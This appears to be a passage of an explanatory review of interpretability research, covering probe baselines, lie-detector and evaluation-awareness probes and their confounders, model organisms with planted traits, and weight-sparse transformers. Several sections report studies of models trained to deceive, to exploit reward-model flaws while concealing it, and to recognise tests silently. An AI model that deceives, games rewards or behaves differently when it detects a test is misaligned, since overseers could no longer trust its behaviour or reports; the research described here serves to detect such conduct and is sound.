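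These "neurons" are the 768 dimensions of BERT's final residual stream, not the MLP units that Cammarata and others studied in newer models, so the two sets of findings can both be right.

### Stronger baselines for SAE probes

A comparison between two probes can also have a confounder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes built from SAE directions work better than ordinary ones. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and naming an athlete's sport, and ran them on Gemma-2-9B.

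The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Picking the best of many SAE probes after seeing the test results would have favoured SAEs, so the team chose one method per task using separate validation data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score, and it didn't help when training data were scarce or unbalanced either.

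An earlier Anthropic report found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by letting the SAE probe use every token in the text while the baseline used only the last one. The SAE probe then won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When they gave the baseline a good way to use all the tokens too, the SAE probe won on 8.7%, which suggests that much of its apparent advantage came from using more of the text.

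SAE directions helped the team notice problems in the data. In a set of human and AI-written texts, one direction separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary probe led to the same discovery once the team looked at which tokens activated it most. Another SAE direction detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99) but poorly in French translations (0.64), so a label based on English examples would have been too broad.

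### Probes for truth and deception

Honest and dishonest answers usually differ in more than whether they are true. Models are trained to be honest, so they normally assign true answers a higher probability. Researchers also often obtain lies by instructing a model to lie. A probe trained on such examples might detect the instruction or the answer's probability instead of dishonesty.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reduced the problem to a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either one. With rivals they are always opposite, which means that the probe's two scores must satisfy

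$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1$

One version of Gemma-2-9B learned through reinforcement learning to deceive every rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 as a truth detector on the model's conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may just be detecting a stored copy of it.

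Retraining a probe for each condition can also produce false differences. Jayabahu tested 14 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes trained separately for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe scored at least 0.875 on all 14.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for confounders in eight existing probes. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant. A role-playing model isn't lying in the everyday sense, but the team chose this definition because users would see the same false content either way.

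At first the instruction to play a character gave away the answer, since only false answers followed it. The team therefore placed both the true and the false answer after the same character instruction. They also built three tests in which truth runs against one suspected confounder:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more likely one.
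- Persona's belief: the model plays someone who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

The table gives the AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
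|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

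These probes look about equally good in the first column, but the compliance test shows that the four older ones track obedience rather than truth when the two conflict. Only one existing probe scored above 0.5 on that test, and it ranked every pair backwards on the persona's belief.

The last row shows the team's own probe. Its training examples include true answers that disobey an order, so its perfect score on compliance is expected. Its scores on the characters are better evidence because it wasn't trained on them, and those scores were at least 0.900 on all three models. Some confounders are still unknown. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character instruction.

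Topic seems to be less of a problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but the probes did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that false statements were expected. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them.

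A direction that works for every kind of truth therefore exists, but the model may not use it. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along this general direction, the model's answers got slightly worse. Pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers.

Newer probes have done well on another kind of lie. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), models answered questions with an answer key in view, then had to say whether they would have given the same answer without it. On most of the larger models, one probe caught 53 to 97% of the lies and wrongly flagged at most 7% of honest replies. But on two smaller models, that probe and a related one wrongly flagged 20 to 97% of honest replies.

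### Probes for recognising a test

Researchers usually build probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by contrasting test prompts with ordinary ones. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) took the difference between average activations in the two settings and compared the resulting probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. Those baselines don't account for layout, a possible confounder because many benchmarks are multiple-choice and ordinary requests seldom are.

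Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied purpose and format separately. One set of prompts came from benchmarks and another from real users of ChatGPT. A language model rewrote some of the user requests as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue dataset served as conversational test prompts. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, on benchmark questions against user requests, and another on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as a test:

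| Prompts | Usual training | All four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the format. Length and tone could not explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests, and rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect. The rewriting also introduced a confounder, because the language model sometimes filled in the answer. Until Devbunova removed those answers, the probe labelled only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

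The second probe's success does not show that Llama represents being tested. Both sets of user requests came from one source and the test prompts came from others, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources, or the style of the model that did the rewriting. An opening line of dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so the 100% is more likely to reflect where the line came from than what it was for.

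Other researchers match their prompts more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that have the same task, style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. According to the paper, the probe is unlikely to capture anything unrelated. But Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that this wording matters a great deal even when the task text is identical.

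Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest real use, and paired them to make 36 contrasts. Two directions built from the same contrast but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different contrasts averaged 0.37. The choice of contrast also determined whether larger models appeared more aware of tests. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 contrasts and negative for 15.

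The standard scoring data are also flawed, because the "test" half of the 400 prompts consists of artificial multiple-choice questions. A classifier that only counted words, without using a language model, told the halves apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions that contained no information about testing, by randomly swapping the two sides of each training pair. These directions reached 70 to 116% of the scores that Archit Manek had published for four models.

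*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that scores rise with model size across 15 models, with a correlation of 0.600. Reporting the best layer inflates every score by chance, but when Noël corrected for this, the correlation fell only to 0.561. Noël did not have the data to check the finding against directions that carry no information.

All these studies label prompts by their source or wording, which does not show whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to supply that label by adding a section sign (§) to its answer when it takes a prompt to be a test. The trained model rarely mentions tests in its written reasoning.

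The team then applied ten linear probes, 22 measures based on the Jacobian lens, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None of them reliably predicted the sign. The team had built all these tools on the original model so that the tools could not learn what the sign meant. The tools might therefore have failed partly because the extra training changed how the model represents tests.

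The sign is an imperfect label. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 2.6% of prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Telling the model that it was being tested raised the StrongREJECT figure to 93.9%, so the sign depends on more than format. But without that hint, the sign appeared mostly on tests that looked like exams.

### Changing one attribute at a time

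In these cases, researchers are interested in one property and treat the others as a nuisance. Facts about a city are harder to separate, because its country, continent and language are all real attributes and are related to each other. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a method can find one such attribute and change it without changing the rest.

Suppose a method has identified a set of directions as encoding Paris's continent. The experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replaces the activations along those directions with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". With the same replacement, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". *Cause* is the share of prompts where the target attribute changes as intended, and *Iso* is the share where the other attributes stay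 the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

Each entity type has its own attributes. They include birth year and field for Nobel laureates, and colour and size for physical objects. These are average scores on Llama2-7B:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions trained to change the target | 56.5% | 57.3% |
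| Directions trained to change the target and preserve the rest | 60.1% | 65.6% |

On RAVEL, a replacement that did nothing would score about 50%, as in the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues ran on partly random SAEs. The SAE tested on RAVEL did no better. The best method was trained on the same two goals that the benchmark measures, although it was tested on entities or prompts it had not seen. *SAEBench* (2025) adapted RAVEL for SAEs. *MIB* (2025) reuses the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL, and replacing the whole activation fails there too.

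None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, although language and continent could be separated. The model may store country and language together. It may also reasonably infer a city's language from its country, since people in Paris might well speak Japanese if Paris were in Japan. RAVEL counts "Japanese" as an error here, so a low *Iso* score can come from the model's inference as well as from a badly chosen direction.

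### What matching leaves behind

Matching removes only the confounders that someone has thought of. Devbunova matched length and tested tone, but the source of the prompts still varied with their purpose. Von Klinski and colleagues identified three confounders, and the result on Gemma 4 suggests at least one more.

Researchers also cannot simply match on every property. Balancing ten yes-or-no properties requires examples of all 1,024 combinations, and Devbunova had 1,076 prompts in each of the two main sets, or about one per combination. Many combinations are also rare in real text. People rarely phrase a request for help as a multiple-choice question or answer a sum with a choice between "(13)" and "[11]".

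Language models increasingly write the missing examples, in which two usually correlated properties conflict, and the text they produce has patterns of its own. These examples can show which property a probe follows, but they are a poor guide to how often it will be wrong in ordinary conversations, where the two properties usually agree. Estimating that error rate takes a separate sample of natural text.

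## Training networks to remove confounders

Devbunova could match the lengths of prompts but had no control over what Llama had read during training. Researchers who train a model themselves can keep some confounders out of it, as Şahin and colleagues did when they stopped rewarding copying in HAPAX. Compiled networks give even more control but barely resemble language models. Other teams have stayed closer to ordinary models by inventing all the text that a model learns from, adding one known behaviour to an existing model, or limiting how many connections a network can use.

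### Invented biographies

A chatbot that knows when Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned the date from a biography or memorised the answer to that exact question. Filtering the training text would not settle which, because a similar question could remain in French or in ungrammatical English. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people.

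Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and city of work. A program chose these at random, except for the city of work, which is always where the employer has its headquarters. It then wrote six sentences about each person, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), puts the number of possible biographies per person at $50^6 \times 6!$, or about 11 trillion. Experimenters can therefore control how many times a fact appears in the training data and, separately, how many different wordings it appears in.

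The main experiment had three steps:

1. Train a model with 124 million parameters on everyone's biographies.
2. Fine-tune it, which means training it further, on questions and answers about half of the people.
3. Ask the same six questions about the other half.

The model had read biographies of the people in the test but had never seen a question about them.

| Biographies of each person | Average accuracy in the test |
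|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in random orders | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person failed the test even though it had memorised the biographies. When it read one, it predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after going through the biographies 1,350 times.

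To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a probe could predict a person's employer from each model's activations at earlier points in the biography. With one biography per person, the probe was right only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to 99.5%. The model seemed to have linked the employer to the facts that came before it instead of to the person. A question contains only the person's name, so the model could not retrieve the answer. With five varied biographies per person, the probe was almost always right as soon as the person's name had appeared.

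Because the data are invented, a model cannot have seen the test questions before, but the templates introduced a confounder of their own. Most of the 9.7% overall accuracy came from birth dates, on which accuracy was 33%. The birth date always came straight after the name, but someone who had used only this version of the data might have concluded that models store dates better than employers. The city of work was the hardest attribute for a similar reason. It is determined by the employer, so a model can link cities to companies without linking either to the person.

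The result also depends on when the questions enter training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained another model on a mixture of the biographies and half of the questions, with questions making up 80% of the entries. It scored 86.6% on the remaining questions, even with one biography per person. The model learned the answers from the questions first and later connected them to the biographies, which they compare to studying to pass a test. Adding varied biographies for some people also raised accuracy for others who had only one, so what a model can retrieve about one person depends partly on how the data describe other people.

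There is some evidence that the main finding applies more broadly. It held for a second architecture and for more natural biographies written by Llama, and Allen-Zhu and Li cite later work that confirmed it in the pretrained Llama-7B. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses similar biographies and cites earlier research to argue that small models trained on them store and use knowledge much as large ones do. The study of athletes in Pythia-2.8B is also consistent with the finding, since a linear probe could read the sport once the model had processed the name. But web text describes famous athletes in many ways, so that study does not test the more surprising prediction that a model may be able to recite a fact it has seen in only one form but not answer questions about it. The finding does not extend to every architecture, since models similar to BERT mostly failed to retrieve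 answers of several words, however varied the biographies were.

### Planting a known behaviour

Training a large model from scratch on invented text would take too much computation for most teams, and the model would learn nothing beyond that text. Fine-tuning an existing model to have a known trait takes less computation, and researchers can then test whether interpretability methods can find the trait. They call the fine-tuned model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

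Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. The teams' methods later informed audits of production models. Sheshadri and colleagues released a replica of the model from the exercise so that others could test their own methods on it.

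However, the fine-tuning data for a model organism are usually almost all about the planted trait, and this can leave marks unrelated to how the model produces the behaviour. In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that these marks are easy to find. They studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The planted traits included treating false claims about baking cakes as true, giving risky financial advice and keeping a word secret in a guessing game.

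The team ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the trait, and averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer:

$\bar{\delta}_j = \dfrac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activation at position $j$ in text $i$, and the team used only the first five positions. They translated each average into tokens. Typically, between 20 and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the type of organism and the model. They also added the average to the organism's activations while it generated text. One organism had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the team steered it this way and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the output included a "cozy cat coffee".

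An AI agent then tried to work out what each organism had learned. It could send prompts to the organism and the original model. A second language model, which knew the answer, graded its conclusion from 1 to 5:

| Evidence available to the agent | Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or higher) | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
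| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activations that lay along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's values. In all three models tested, this made the organism worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. In two of them, it also made the organism better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace was a harmful side effect. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than that of a comparison direction.

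A method can therefore pass a test on a model organism by detecting this constant lean, without revealing anything about what determines when the model shows the trait. Such a method would be less useful on a commercial chatbot, because the team found few or no such traces from the broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chat assistant. *Diff Mining* reveals what an organism learned without using activations, including on unrelated text, by comparing only the scores that two models give to possible next tokens.

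### Mixing in ordinary text

Minder and colleagues proposed mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, so that a constant lean towards the trait would no longer lower the training loss. They kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts greatly reduced the traces. With equal numbers, the agent's average grade was below 2 in every setting. But the smaller Llama model also learned the false facts less firmly, so its traces may have faded partly because the trait was weaker.

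Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed this confounder in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to build 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. The traits were the false cake facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training until organisms with the same trait showed it about equally often, usually to within six percentage points.

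When the trait was equally strong in the organisms being compared, mixing in unrelated data no longer hid it reliably. The team tested this with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the trait substantially harder to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Mixed organisms may have needed more intensive training to reach the same strength, which could have restored some of the traces. The two studies also used different tools, so mixing may still hide the particular differences Minder and colleagues measured.

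Other methods more consistently made the trait harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues rewrote part of the data from one stage of a model's original training so that the model had the trait from that stage on, and these organisms were often among the hardest to read. They also trained fresh models, called students, on an organism's answers. The oracles identified the trait in the students 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the organisms trained directly. The students learned from ordinary-sounding answers, which may be why they lacked the traces that artificial fine-tuning data leave.

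The ranking of the training methods changed with the trait and the underlying model. A tool that does well on organisms from one recipe may therefore have succeeded because of the recipe. The best results also usually came from comparing an organism with its original model, but investigators of a commercial model often have no version without the suspected trait.

Planting a trait can also cause wider damage. According to *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, most organisms have much less coherent preferences than the models they came from. *How to train your model organism*, which also describes the experiment with planted decision rules, reports that fine-tuning changed the style of organisms' written reasoning. Mixing in chat data made this change worse in all six comparisons on models with planted medical biases. Those models had almost no readable activation traces before mixing, so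 there was little for mixing to remove.

The paper recommends direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of ordinary fine-tuning on examples. It then suggests averaging the organism's weights with the original's:

$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$

In one model with a bias about patients' age, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before and brought the model's other behaviour closer to the original's. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to be useful. Less damage did not always make a bias easier to find. The Jacobian lens showed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept better chat ability. These are correlations, so something else about the training may explain them.

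### Transformers with mostly zero weights

A network trained on invented data or given a planted trait can still use the same parts for many tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to discourage this by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. A zero weight means no connection, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands (OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025).

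After every training step, the program applies a simple rule to each weight $w$:

$w \leftarrow \begin{cases} w & \text{if } |w| \geq \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$

It sets $\tau$ separately for each matrix so that the same fraction of weights stays nonzero in all of them. Training starts with every weight available and usually tightens the limit over the first half of the run. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The team also kept only about a quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

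To find circuits, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few parts as possible while holding the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They fixed each part the mask removed at its average value over the training text.

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one. One sparse model does this as follows:

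1. The opening token activates two neurons in the first MLP. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 looks for the position where the first neuron was active. This leads it back to the opening mark, past everything in between.
3. The head copies the value of the second neuron from that position to the end of the string.
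4. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. The circuit's two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections in total, few enough that the team hopes researchers could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

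Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with ordinary weights) that predicted code about equally well. Deleting a task's circuit from the sparse model made the model much worse at that task.

The team also worked out what determines whether a model closes a list with one bracket or two. The model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the team predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did.

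Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit has hundreds of connections to the rest of the network and would be hard to trace for someone who didn't know the task. Larger circuits for more complex behaviour may be too complicated for people to follow without automated help.

### The cost of sparsity

For a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but also makes the model worse at predicting text. Adding neurons while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply large blocks of numbers at once, so scattered zeros save little computation.

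Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most advanced ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

### Small circuits that mislead

Sparse training makes it less likely that one component does many unrelated jobs, but the method for extracting circuits can still produce a wrong explanation. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple English stories and again found that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. Drori then tried to extract a circuit for a nonsense task that the model had no reason to learn, in which it had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The extraction method built a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more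 than 95% accurate. The equivalent real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names always had opposite genders during the search for a circuit, so a circuit could use the gender of the first name or reverse the gender of the second. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs used the second name and failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of those same-gender cases, so it must have used a different method.

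Drori replaced deleted activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may also have made them less faithful. The results are evidence against the extraction method, not against sparse training itself. One commenter suggested deleting different random subsets of the unwanted nodes instead of all of them at once. Otherwise, a search can find a set of deletions whose effects happen to cancel, leaving the right answer.

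Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model describe those places. They then restored the weight only where the description applied. A description was good if restoring the weight recovered at least 75% of the lost performance there and no more than 25% everywhere else, and if the description applied to at most half of the text.

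On fresh text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably. The figure was 9.6% in the sparse model trained on stories, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Weights in the dense models usually had smaller effects, which makes them harder to describe, but the sparse models also did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size. This supports the claim that sparse training makes weights easier to understand, although most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no adequate description.

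### Linking sparse models to dense ones

A sparse model might solve a task differently from a dense one because it has so few connections. Gao and colleagues' training data is another difference, since language models wrote all of the code, and the team asked for some of it to be especially simple and repetitive. The clearest sign that a finding carries over to dense models is that dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may average brackets in the same way, but other methods could also fail on long lists.

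For a more direct link, the team trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before every attention layer and MLP, they added a bridge, a pair of simple maps that translate activations from one model to the other and back. Training rewarded accurate translation, and it rewarded the two models for jointly reproducing the dense model's output when one processed the earlier layers and the other processed the rest.

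They tried this on a four-layer dense model. In its sparse partner, they found a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. They then translated the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, a similar change made the model more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

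These experiments suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a form that the bridge can access. They do not show that the dense model uses the same steps as the sparse model, which the team had trained to imitate it. A dense model could store the same information but compute it in a more complicated way.

Gao and colleagues see two ways to make the approach useful for larger models. Researchers could build sparse models up to about GPT-3's ability and look for patterns that also appear in dense models. They could also train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take less computation than covering everything a large model does.
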